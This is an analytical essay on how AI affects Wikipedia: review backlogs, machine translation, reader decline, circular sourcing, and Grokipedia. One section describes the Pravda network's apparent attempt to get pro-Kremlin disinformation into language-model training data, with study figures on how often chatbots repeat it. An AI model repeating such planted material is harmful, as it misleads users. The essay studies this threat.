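| The community accepts only 80 drafts a day | 80 | 80 | 0 |

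A check might fall to 24 minutes because of better tools, such as software that checks citations, or because a tired reviewer skips the last two sources. The backlog looks the same either way, so a stable backlog doesn't prove that the quality of checking is stable.

Most new text on Wikipedia also goes live before anyone has checked it. In the starting example, a fifth of all new text is never checked unless something changes, and developers who download the encyclopedia get that text too. The English edition's ban on machine-written articles is partly an attempt to reduce the amount of new text, while the Korean edition tried a different approach.

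### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

WikiVault is an editing tool that a Korean Wikipedian built around a language model. Wikimedia Korea, the local association, funded and tested it, and it became available in spring 2025. One editor estimated that the Korean Wikipedia had about 10% as many articles as the English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors. Sources in Korean are also relatively scarce, so translation from English is one of the main ways to add articles.

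An editor picks an English article, and WikiVault looks up the Korean counterparts of its links and templates. A language model translates the text, and the program repairs citations and formatting. The editor sees the two versions side by side, corrects the Korean one and publishes it. WikiVault can also search the web and draft an article from scratch, but editors hardly use this, partly because the sources it finds are often blogs that Wikipedia doesn't accept.

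*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, October 2026) combined interviews with ten users, the edition's public edit logs up to 23 February 2026, and comparisons between WikiVault articles and similar ones. Only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months. Their edits with it made up 0.63% of all edits but created 11.1% of new articles (7,607) and supplied 27.0% of added text. Nearly 80% of these editors had already made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool.

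WikiVault made some long-postponed work possible. One editor used it to translate an article he had meant to tackle for two decades. But editors didn't increase their checking to match the time they saved on drafting, and they had very different ideas of what checking meant. One compared the English original with both WikiVault's and Google Translate's versions before deciding on the wording. Another usually published the output immediately and added the review to a personal to-do list.

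Korean Wikipedia already had a category for unreviewed translations, which organisers had been able to clear with group events. With WikiVault, the category grew faster than they expected. One interviewee counted 3,366 articles still waiting for review. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 1,700 hours. WikiVault averaged about 20 users a month, so if they had to do all the reviewing themselves, each would need to spend more than 80 hours on it.

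Editors first created a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault translations and formed a team to work through it. When the backlog persisted, they tried to reduce the supply. One editor, who valued the tool and feared that somebody would propose banning AI altogether, suggested setting a daily limit for each user and letting administrators cut off people who abused the tool. The limit took effect on 23 February 2026, the last day of the study's data, so the study can't show whether it worked.

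### Longer articles, but not more editing

Song and colleagues matched 4,360 new WikiVault articles with other new articles from the same week on the same broad topic, all of which had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. They were also 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed in the week they were created, probably because the raw translations were being tidied. After that week, other people were not consistently more likely to edit them than the shorter articles. Each paragraph therefore probably got less attention, though edit logs don't record people who read an article and found nothing to fix.

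Existing articles, by contrast, were 8.2 percentage points more likely to be edited again in the week after a WikiVault edit than similar articles without one. The difference faded within a month.

The researchers didn't match authors for experience when they compared new articles. WikiVault users are unusually experienced, and experienced editors might write longer articles even without WikiVault. The study also didn't check whether the translations were accurate, so more than a quarter of the edition's new text has an unknown error rate.

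### What comes across with the English text

A translated article keeps the editorial decisions made in the original. One Korean editor thought that calling an athlete "one of the world's best" broke Korean Wikipedia's neutrality rule, even with a source, though English articles do this. The same editor had to replace the English edition's Russian-derived spellings of Central Asian names. English articles also tend to leave out background that Korean readers may need.

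Footnotes are copied too, often without a fresh check. An editor who could not get some of the cited books in Korea said that using WikiVault means assuming the English article's sources are sound. If a footnote in the English article fails verification, the Korean one probably will too, yet a reader who compares the two editions will find that they agree. Comparing language editions is one of the few easy ways to notice a slanted article, and this copying makes it less informative.

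Some editors told the researchers that colleagues had begun to treat the English edition's layout and style as the correct ones. Others worried that Korean Wikipedia would become a mirror of the English one. They held an editing event for local subjects, and one editor travelled to Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and collect material. So far, editors have kept producing articles with no English counterpart at a steady rate. But few people use the tool, and the balance could change if many more did.

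### Legitimacy, limitations and legibility

Song and colleagues identify three conditions that helped the community learn from WikiVault: legitimacy, because a community member built it for work the community cared about; limits on who could use it; and legibility, because a tag in the page history marks each edit made with it. They think it is too early to say whether the tool has been good for the edition. Since this is one case with no comparison, the conditions are best read as hypotheses, and some are more convincing than others.

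The evidence is strongest for legibility, meaning that reviewers can identify text made with a tool. Editors could categorize WikiVault translations, count them and argue about a known number only because the software had tagged them. Users can avoid the tag, but they have little reason to while the tool is allowed. The English edition's reviewers have no such count, because its ban discourages users from labeling their text honestly.

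The limitations partly targeted the number of users rather than how much they published. WikiVault's developers made people switch it on in their settings because they feared that a crowd of users would leave a mess. Few people did, but those 55 users still produced more than the volunteers could review. A daily limit per person restricts output more directly, but total output still rises with the number of users. If each of the 55 could publish just two translations a day, the edition could receive 110 a day, compared with the 25 or so new articles that WikiVault users actually created. A more reliable rule might let people publish another translation only after somebody has reviewed one of their earlier ones.

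It is harder to judge whether WikiVault was introduced legitimately. The people behind it didn't announce it until it worked, because they expected a long and tiring argument about AI. The edition's rules allowed this, since new tools need no prior approval. Editors who object to AI might still see it as avoiding consent. The study doesn't show how many do, because all its interviewees had used WikiVault, and one later became a co-author. Still, English Wikipedia editors stopped the Wikimedia Foundation's AI summaries within days, and the contrast suggests that people accept an experiment more readily from a colleague who will have to live with the results.

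Checking a translation requires an editor who knows both languages and the edition's customs, which Korean editors learned partly by translating articles by hand. If newcomers start with WikiVault instead, in ten years the edition may have fewer people able to review the tool's output. However, one newcomer said he might have given up on Wikipedia's formatting codes without the tool.

### Small language editions

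Korean has tens of millions of speakers, and its Wikipedia has hundreds of active editors in a typical week, but many other editions have only a handful. In those editions, automated text can arrive so much faster than volunteers can check it that they have no realistic prospect of catching up.

*Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that bots have written over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated more than a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition, and others dispute their quality. If the Cebuano edition's few active users each read ten articles a day, together they would need almost seven years to read the whole edition once.

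When a bot fills in a template, a reviewer can check the template, the data and a sample of the articles instead of reading every article. Someone has to read all of a machine translation, because it may get one sentence right and reverse the meaning of the next.

Reviewers also have to know the language, so only the hours of fluent volunteers count towards *H* in the backlog formula. An outsider who wants to help a small language can paste English articles into a translation program and publish hundreds of pages without being able to read them. If the edition has no active fluent editors, *H* is zero and every page joins the backlog.

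People who didn't speak Greenlandic wrote most of the articles on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and much of the later text was poor machine translation. In 2025 the edition's administrator asked for it to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed. Closing an edition stops the damage from growing, but it also takes away a place where speakers could write something better. A less drastic option is to delete the suspect pages and let only people who have shown they know the language publish new ones, which works only if Wikipedia's volunteers can find such people.

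Bad pages in a small language can do more harm to AI models than bad pages in English. Suppose Wikipedia supplies a share *w* of all the text a developer can find in a language, and a share *q* of that edition is nonsense. Even if everything else is clean, the nonsense makes up

$$w \times q$$

of what the model reads in that language. If Wikipedia supplies half the text and 60% of the edition is bad, the share is 30%. If 60% of the English Wikipedia were equally bad, the dedicated copy in Olmo 3's training mix would contribute only about 0.02% of the total. The figures for the small language are invented, but Wikipedia can plausibly be one of the largest collections of text for a language with little presence online.

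A model trained on such pages may learn invented words and English sentence patterns as if speakers used them. People then get worse translations from it, and some will paste them into Wikipedia. Damage to particular models is hard to measure because few developers publish their sources for each language. A test that used the edition as its reference could also penalise a model for writing the language correctly.

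### The fall in readers

The hours in *H* are unpaid, so they depend on new volunteers arriving and existing ones wanting to stay. Most editors were readers first. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. It describes as structural the decline in visits from Google, which historically brought in nearly 90% of visitors.

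The most quoted figure is an 8% fall in human page views in 2025. In May of that year, the Foundation noticed unusually high traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to be human. It revised its methods for recognising bots, and the new count was roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Foundation's Marshall Miller, who attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, especially search engines that answer questions directly. The measured fall depends on how well the Foundation can tell people from bots, and the comparison alone can't separate AI from other causes. Jimmy Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster", according to TechCentral.ie.

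Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolate one possible cause, Google's AI Overviews. These machine-written answers appear above the search results and became standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. The researchers compared how visits from search engines changed after May 2024 for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and for a similar set in English and French. Visits to the English versions fell 5.45% more than visits to the German ones and 4.82% more than visits to the French ones. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

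The effect of seeing a summary is probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed the summaries for only some searches. However, the estimate stays clearly negative only if unrelated shifts after the launch were at most 35% to 40% as large as the biggest one before it. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure.

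### The fall in editors

The number of editors began falling long before chatbots appeared. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the English edition from 2001 to July 2025. It reports that the number of people editing articles each month has fallen 69% from its peak and the number of article edits 55%, so the average remaining editor makes about 44% more edits. The most active 1% now do a larger share of the work on articles and their talk pages. Losing a few of these people would reduce review capacity much more than losing the same number of average editors.

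These figures need some caution because the study counts 18.2 billion edits, more than ten times what 25 years at the current rate of 4.5 million a month would produce. The trends could still be right if every month's count was inflated equally.

New registrations across the Wikimedia projects also fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while total edits rose 37%. These figures come from *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay that a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board wrote with help from Claude. Henner concludes that a shrinking group is doing more work. That may be right, but Henner divides edits by new accounts, which doesn't show how much each active editor does, because most accounts never become regular contributors. The totals also cover every project, not just Wikipedia.

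The draft plan adds that the most active administrators and other trusted volunteers are not being replaced fast enough. Losing one of them reduces review capacity more than losing an occasional contributor does.

### Scrapers and paid access

AI companies also add to the cost of running the site. Wales says that "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money". The companies' scrapers, programs that download pages in bulk, request obscure articles and large media files that people seldom open. Bandwidth used for media downloads has grown by half since January 2024.

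The Foundation has responded by selling companies a faster and more dependable supply of the same text, called Wikimedia Enterprise. It also slows down some scrapers, as *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports, and has started to block others. In the year from July 2026, the Foundation aims to move more commercial bots to the paid service and halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026). It also wants to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

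This money can keep the servers running, but it doesn't buy review hours, because the Foundation doesn't employ people to write or check articles. It can pay for better tools that make each check faster, and for features that help newcomers stay. Paying reviewers directly would be a far bigger change. Volunteers might resent doing the same work unpaid, and critics would ask whether reviewers paid with Google's money were independent of Google.

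### The free-rider argument

These trends suggest that AI could gradually weaken one of its own best sources. Chatbots and search engines answer questions with what volunteers wrote, so people visit Wikipedia less. Henner gives three reasons why this matters: visitors see the donation appeals, some notice a mistake and become editors, and editors like to know people read their work. With fewer visits, Wikipedia could therefore have less money, fewer new editors and less motivated ones, and the articles that AI systems draw on could get worse.

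Each company might regret Wikipedia's decay and still do nothing to prevent it. Suppose ten companies would each lose $20 million a year if Wikipedia decayed, and preventing it would cost $100 million. Together they would lose $200 million, so the spending is worthwhile, but no single company would pay $100 million to save $20 million. Each would prefer the others to pay. Selling a faster service partly solves this problem, because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get it.

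There is fairly good evidence that AI summaries replace some visits, but much weaker evidence that lost visits lead to less editing. Euronews (2025) describes a study of twelve Wikipedia language editions, six in languages where ChatGPT was available and six where it wasn't. Between January 2021 and January 2024, activity didn't drop in any of them. Readership grew, though less where ChatGPT was available. King's College London, where the researchers work, presents this as evidence against the most alarming predictions, but also warns about the cost of scraping. The study period ended before Google launched AI Overviews.

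Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, did find a decline, but only for some articles. They compared Wikipedia articles with what ChatGPT produced on the same subjects. After ChatGPT launched, new and popular articles that closely resembled its output lost more views and edits than less similar articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe that study's evidence on editing as weaker than its evidence on views, and Song and colleagues summarise the effects on Wikipedia editing as muted.

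Reeves and colleagues compared edits to discussion and policy pages with edits to articles. Right after ChatGPT appeared, edits to policy and project pages dropped by 22% relative to article edits, but the researchers found almost no lasting change in the longer trends. Their comparison would have missed a decline that affected articles and discussions equally.

A shortage of recruits takes years to show, so the muted results don't refute the free-rider argument. Suppose a fifth of editors leave every year and new ones normally replace them exactly. If recruitment then falls by 8%, in line with readership, the number of editors is only 1.6% lower after one year and 3.9% lower after three. A study could easily miss a change that small amid normal variation. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote in a March bulletin that the drop in readers was already affecting new accounts and contributions,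 but it gave no figures.

The long decline in editors also weakens the claim that AI is the main cause. Henner, who is very worried, thinks AI is speeding up a shift already under way among young people from searching and reading to scrolling. If so, even generous payments from AI companies would leave much of the recruitment problem unsolved.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, shows that a volunteer project can shrink much faster. Song and colleagues cite several studies that found that the number of questions fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Programmers could easily turn to a chatbot instead, which answers at once and accepts questions that others have already asked.

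Asking a question on Stack Overflow is itself a contribution. Someone who asks a chatbot instead leaves no public question for others to answer, so the next person with the same problem finds nothing. A Wikipedia reader who gets a birth date from a chatbot almost certainly wasn't going to edit the article, so Wikipedia loses a contribution only in the rare case where the visit would have led to an edit.

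This difference probably explains why the effect on Wikipedia has been so much milder. It will protect Wikipedia less if chatbots start to replace editing as well as reading. For example, someone who notices an error in a chatbot's answer may correct the chatbot and never open the article it came from.

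## Independence: when the reference depends on what it is meant to check

Volunteers who don't have time to open every footnote have even less time to find out where a source got its information. If the information came from a chatbot, a Wikipedia article that cites the source correctly can still repeat the chatbot's mistake. A tester who checks the chatbot against that article will find that they agree and miss the mistake.

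A reference corpus is independent of an AI system if it is no more likely to be wrong about the claims that the system gets wrong than about any others:

$$P(\text{reference wrong} \mid \text{model wrong}) = P(\text{reference wrong})$$

Independence is different from accuracy. An old gazetteer may be full of copying mistakes, but those mistakes are unrelated to a chatbot's. A book of the chatbot's own answers may be very accurate and still be useless for finding that chatbot's errors, because it repeats them.

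Independence is also different from human authorship. Someone can write an article about a beetle by hand using only web pages that a model made up. The article complies with a ban on machine-written text, and even a perfect detector would not flag it. Rambot, a computer program, generated its articles on American towns from census data, so a chatbot's mistakes could not have affected them.

Independence also depends on which system is being tested. An encyclopedia written by one company's model could help check another company's model, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes.

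### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing is support for a claim that leads back, through other publications, to the claim itself. Wikipedia had this problem long before language models. A well-known German case from February 2009 went like this:

1. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a politician with a long string of first names, was about to become economics minister. An anonymous user added a false one, "Wilhelm", to his article on the German Wikipedia.
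2. Journalists copied the list, and outlets including the tabloid Bild and the news site Spiegel Online published it.
3. A Wikipedia editor doubted the name and wanted a source.
4. Spiegel Online's report served as the source, so "Wilhelm" stayed in the article.
5. The prankster explained the hoax on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press.

The editors at step 4 followed the verifiability policy. They had a reputable publication that matched the article exactly, but the publication's only evidence for the name was the article itself.

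Copying also makes agreement between sources misleading. If three newspapers check a name separately and each gets it wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 8,000. If two of them copy the third, the chance is one in 20. A reader who sees three matching reports can't tell whether the newspapers checked separately or copied.

A language model can take the newspaper's place in this loop. Suppose a chatbot invents an opening date for a bridge, a website publishes the answer, and a Wikipedia editor cites the website. Software that checks citations will pass the footnote because the page contains the date. A later test against Wikipedia will count the invented date as a supported claim.

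### Machine-written news sites

Next, a French technology news outlet, has been looking for French-language news sites written by language models. It had found 1,000 by January 2025 and nearly 20,000 by November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with Wikimédia France, the local Wikimedia association. Between those dates, Next (2025) counted 8,900 sites that were wholly or partly machine-written.

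These counts cover only sites that Next detected, so some of the growth may come from more thorough searching. Readers have also sent in more than 5,000 reports through Next's browser extension, which warns people when they open a listed site. But the audience has grown too. Truong reports that 25% of people in France visited such sites in October 2025. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a study by the online publishers' association GESTE, Next and the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie, puts the share at nearly 40%.

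Truong describes sites that imitate the look and vocabulary of the press to attract traffic, earn advertising money or run influence campaigns. Most people who run these sites probably don't care about Wikipedia, but a volunteer searching for a source can easily mistake one for a local newspaper.

LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references in Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of the AI-generated news sites, an average of about 14 each. Not all of the claims cited to them are false. If a site paraphrased a real newspaper report, the claim may be true, and an editor can cite the newspaper instead. If the model made up the claim, there is no better source, and the editor has to remove the claim itself, because deleting only the footnote would leave it in place and hide where it came from.

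Next and Wikimédia France are trying to remove unreliable machine-written sources from Wikipedia by sharing lists of sites. Next's journalists judge by eye whether a site is mostly machine-written, and Wikipedia's volunteers review the citations to it and decide whether they can stay. The first list, in 2025, contained just over 800 sites that Wikipedia was already citing, and the volunteers found no false positives. If those sites were typical, probably fewer than 0.4% of listings are wrong, but a list of 20,000 could still include up to 75 legitimate sites. The check also can't show how many machine-written sites Next has missed, and a list compiled by eye will tend to miss the carefully made ones.

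In November 2026, the partners announced a larger scheme to remove the existing references and block new ones when somebody tries to add them. Blocking is important because a publisher can open another site cheaply. In Next's 2025 count, 85 publishers ran the 251 sites that had appeared among the thousand most recommended by Google's Discover news feed.

Volunteers are spending December 2026 cleaning up 31 sites in 31 days. At that rate, cleaning up all 2,187 would take almost six years. They could go faster by starting with the sites that Wikipedia cites most, but these numbers are a reason to block bad sources in advance rather than trace their claims afterwards.

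### Sites meant for models to read

Some networks of websites seem to be aimed at software more than at people. The best known is Pravda, a group of well over a hundred sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, exposed an early part of it in 2024. Because the sites attract few human readers but publish millions of articles a year, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network's operators were trying to get its text into the material that language models learn from and search.

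Estimates of its success differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. In a later study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly in answers to questions on which there was little reliable reporting. NewsGuard had chosen its questions around stories that the network was spreading, so its higher figure is unsurprising. The models in both studies are now old.

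The network has also reached Wikipedia. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to Pravda sites on about 1,700 pages in 44 languages. These links show that the encyclopedia and the models can draw on the same bad source, though a link doesn't prove that the sentence beside it is false.

A shared source is enough to destroy independence, even if no model wrote any of the article. Suppose a Pravda site gives a false account of a battle. An editor cites it in a small Wikipedia edition, and a chatbot finds the same account through a search engine. When a tester compares the chatbot's answer with the article, they agree because both repeat the false account.

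### Model-assisted writing in scholarly papers

Wikipedia's editors generally prefer academic publications to news sites, but scholars use language models too. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. It estimates that 89% of the papers from December 2025 show signs of a model's help.

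They didn't try to judge individual papers. They took 379 words that became much more common after chatbots appeared, and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often each would otherwise have occurred. The trend predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these", but 50% did. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the predicted one, the share of assisted texts is at least

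$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The result is a minimum because the calculation assumes every assisted abstract contains the word. To get closer to the true share, the researchers looked for papers containing at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest reliable minimum.

The method depends on predicting how people would have written without chatbots. Some people now copy chatbots' vocabulary, while others avoid words that might make them look like chatbot users. Surveys give some support to the high estimate, though. In one from mid-2025, more than 70% of researchers said they used a model to help them write.

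The 89% may include papers in which a model polished only a few sentences, so it doesn't mean that models invented the findings of nine papers in ten. If a team in Seoul measures the blood pressure of 200 patients and asks a chatbot to improve its English, the numbers still come from the patients, and the model's factual mistakes can't affect them unless it changes the meaning. Holzwarth and colleagues found less assistance in the parts of papers that describe what the researchers did. They estimate that models helped with 32% of passages from Methods sections, compared with 68% of passages of the same length from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results.

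The danger is greater if the model supplies the content, for example by inventing a citation or summarising a study that the author hasn't read. Review articles are especially at risk because they consist mostly of summaries of other studies. They are also the kind of secondary source that Wikipedia favours.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) compared reviews with other papers among computer science preprints, which authors post before peer review. They counted surveys and position papers as reviews. They estimate that models generated 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers in 2025, up from 12.9% and 6.2% in 2023. The detector Pangram gave higher figures for 2025, 43.3% and 23.3%. Both estimates are based mainly on titles and abstracts, which a model may have written even if the authors wrote the rest.

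An editor can protect an article by tracing a review's claim back to the study that made the measurement. This takes longer, and Wikipedia's rule against original research limits how far editors can interpret such studies themselves.

### A more accurate reference can expose fewer errors

In the earlier example, a model is wrong on 2% of true-or-false claims, a human-written reference is wrong on 3%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 10,000 claims, both are wrong on only six, so the other 194 of the model's 200 errors, or 97%, appear as disagreements with the reference.

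Now suppose the tester switches to a machine-written reference that is wrong about only 100 claims (1%), but the model makes the same 100 mistakes. The model and the reference agree on these claims, so the test finds only the model's other 100 errors, or half the total.

| | Human-written reference, 3% wrong | Machine-written reference, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that the reference shares | 6 | 100 |
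| Model errors exposed | 194 (97%) | 100 (50%) |
| Disagreements in which the model was right | 294 | 0 |
| Total disagreements to check by hand | 488 | 100 |
| Model's error rate after perfect hand checking | 1.94% | 1% |

Testing against the machine-written reference would lead a tester to conclude that the model is twice as accurate as it is. Checking disagreements by hand can't correct for errors that the model and the reference share, because those errors never show up as disagreements. A tester could still easily prefer this reference, because it has fewer errors, every disagreement is a real mistake by the model, and checking the disagreements takes about a fifth as long.

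Complete sharing is an extreme case. If *m* is the model's error rate, *r* the reference's, and *c* the share of the reference's errors that the model repeats, the share of the model's errors that the test exposes is

$$E = 1 - \frac{c\,r}{m}$$

When *r* is 1% and *m* is 2%, *c* must be no more than 6% for the machine-written reference to expose 97% of the errors. That is hard to achieve if the model being checked, or a closely related one, wrote the reference. A published error rate gives *r* but not *c*.

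### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the largest machine-written encyclopedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 it had six million. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes and maintains them.

Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". He said it would be more complete and balanced. There is a serious case for having a model write an encyclopedia. It can read far more than a volunteer and doesn't get tired, and editors can't win an argument by outlasting their opponents. According to ThePrint, Grokipedia once resolved most suggested corrections within minutes.

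Some of these advantages are real. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) thinks Grokipedia is good at finding obscure details and can add balance that some Wikipedia articles lack. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in his own Wikipedia biography, but thought it dwelt on trivial events and left out criticism of his work.

His Grokipedia biography was eight times as long, and he counted 32 errors in it. Only seven seemed to be details that Grok had invented. Another article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". If Grok wrote a false sentence because it had the fact wrong, having Grok check that sentence is a weak test.

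Grokipedia also started from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of its articles in the week it launched and compared them with Wikipedia's. They found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Some of the others also contained copied passages. For example, both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contain the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996", but Grokipedia's doesn't credit Wikipedia. Anyone who took the two articles as independent confirmation of the date would make the same mistake as the editors who trusted Spiegel Online.

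*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles with many references and recent disputes. So Grokipedia's text differs most from Wikipedia's where Wikipedia's editors had been arguing, and its readers can't see how Grok resolved those disputes.

Where Grok chose its own sources, they were often worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one site that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the corresponding Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia also had a larger share of very poor sources under a separate set of ratings, which combines the views of several outside experts. This second comparison matters because Musk's supporters could object to judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's ratings, which it was created to escape. The study discloses that Triedman works part-time for the Wikimedia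 Foundation's paid service.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) took the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that Grokipedia also covers and had a language model check up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia version. They did the same for articles that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written entirely from memory.

| Checked against Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Written from GPT-5-mini's memory |
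|---|---|---|
| Supported | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| False | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Unverifiable | 19.1% | 13.3% |

A check against other websites gave similar rates of false claims, 1.7% and 0.7%. The rates may be somewhat too high, because a person who reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia found 24 false claims, while the model had found 33.

Both encyclopedias therefore contradict Wikipedia on only a small share of claims, possibly smaller than Wikipedia's own error rate. This doesn't make either of them a better reference than Wikipedia. When Grokipedia copies a mistake from Wikipedia, a check against Wikipedia counts the mistake as supported. The encyclopedia written from memory would also be a very poor test of GPT-5-mini, however few errors it contained, because the test would compare the model's answers with its own memory.

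The same applies to using Grokipedia to test Grok. None of these studies measured how many of Grokipedia's errors Grok repeats when someone asks it directly. If Grok were wrong about 2% of claims, the reference were wrong about 1.8%, and Grok repeated half of the reference's errors, the test would expose 55% of Grok's mistakes.

PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* describes a dataset in which two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", made 57.8% of all edit requests. A model also decided which requests to accept, so most of the process consisted of the AI correcting itself. Corrections might restore some independence if they came from people.

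In August, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reported that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing edits without telling anyone. Readers kept sending corrections, including several pointing out that SpaceX had gone public in June, but no person or system acted on them. The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* notes that none of the six million articles had changed since 24 April. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. Wikipedia's volunteers are slow and overworked, but no single company can halt all their work at once.

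Other AI systems have begun to use Grokipedia. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, and according to a headline that Greenhalgh links to, ChatGPT wasn't the only chatbot drawing on it. It is unclear how often this happens now. In a conversation published by Lawfare, DiResta asked whether such text is also entering the training data for later models.

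DiResta's own experience shows how an error could spread this way. Grokipedia's first article about her claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she explains that the team had not, and that Grok had taken the claim from an unreliable commentator. If another chatbot repeats the claim and cites Grokipedia, a reader who checks the citation will find it there. Two companies' models would then agree, but both would be relying on the same bad source.

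### Models that have learned from Wikipedia

An obvious objection is that Wikipedia isn't independent either. Most language models have read it, so they may already share its mistakes. The objection is sound as far as it goes. With Wikipedia wrong about 3% of claims and the model about 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of Wikipedia's errors that the model repeats | Share of the model's errors exposed |
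|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 97% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 33% | 50% |

If a model had absorbed a third of Wikipedia's errors, Wikipedia would expose the model's mistakes no better than the machine-written reference in the thought experiment. Nobody has established the real share. A model is less likely to learn a false date that appears in one obscure article than one that hundreds of websites repeat, and its training data may include other sources that give the right date. But newer models retain more obscure facts than older ones, and they may retain more obscure errors too.

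A model makes many mistakes that it didn't learn from Wikipedia, such as confusing two people or misremembering an award. Checking the model against Wikipedia can still expose these mistakes, while an encyclopedia written by the same model may well contain them.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia also differ in how errors get corrected. When someone reads a book and fixes a date in Wikipedia, the article becomes a better check on every model that learned the old date, because the correction comes from evidence outside the model. If a model reviews its own encyclopedia, it is likely to approve dates that match what it learned, even when they are wrong. xAI could reduce this problem by having people correct Grokipedia from books and records. Wikipedia would have more of the same problem if it let a model approve edits.

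Testers could measure the overlap instead of assuming it is small. They could collect errors that editors corrected after a model's training data ended, ask the model about each one without letting it search, and count how often it gives the old wrong answer. That would estimate *c* for errors that people eventually notice, though *c* might be different for errors nobody has found.

Search makes the problem harder. If a model looks up a birth year in Wikipedia and the tester checks it against the same article, the answer will match even if the year is wrong. The tester learns only that the model copied the year correctly. To find out whether the year is right, the tester needs evidence that doesn't come from the article, such as a birth register.

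## Copies: how errors pass from the reference into models

When an editor finds a birth register and corrects a birth year in Wikipedia, readers see the right year at once, but a copy downloaded the day before still has the wrong one. AI developers mostly train and test on such copies, so an error can stay in their data for years after Wikipedia has corrected it.

### One false sentence in four places

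Suppose someone changes the stated length of a minor tributary of the Danube from 85 to 58 kilometres on 30 April, and another editor changes it back on 3 May.

The false length may first be copied into a snapshot. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offers complete snapshots once a month. Until January 2026, the Foundation made them twice a month, on the 1st and the 20th. A snapshot dated 1 May will still give the length as 58 kilometres after the article is corrected. The June snapshot has the correct length, but that only helps people who download it.

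Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, an analysis of how quickly editors undo edits, found that about 78% of reverts on the Wikipedias since 2020 came within 48 hours, and 12% came in a later month than the edit. Roughly one reverted edit in eight could therefore end up in a monthly copy. The figures rely on a software tag that looks back only 15 edits, so they miss some slow reverts on busy pages. Some late reverts also undo edits that were fine at the time, for example because a rule has since changed.

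The sentence can then pass from the snapshot into a training set. According to The Signpost, developers take Wikipedia text from the Foundation's files or, perhaps more often, from larger collections such as Common Crawl and The Pile. Each collection has its own copying date, so the delays add up. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia, for example, was more than two years old when the models came out.

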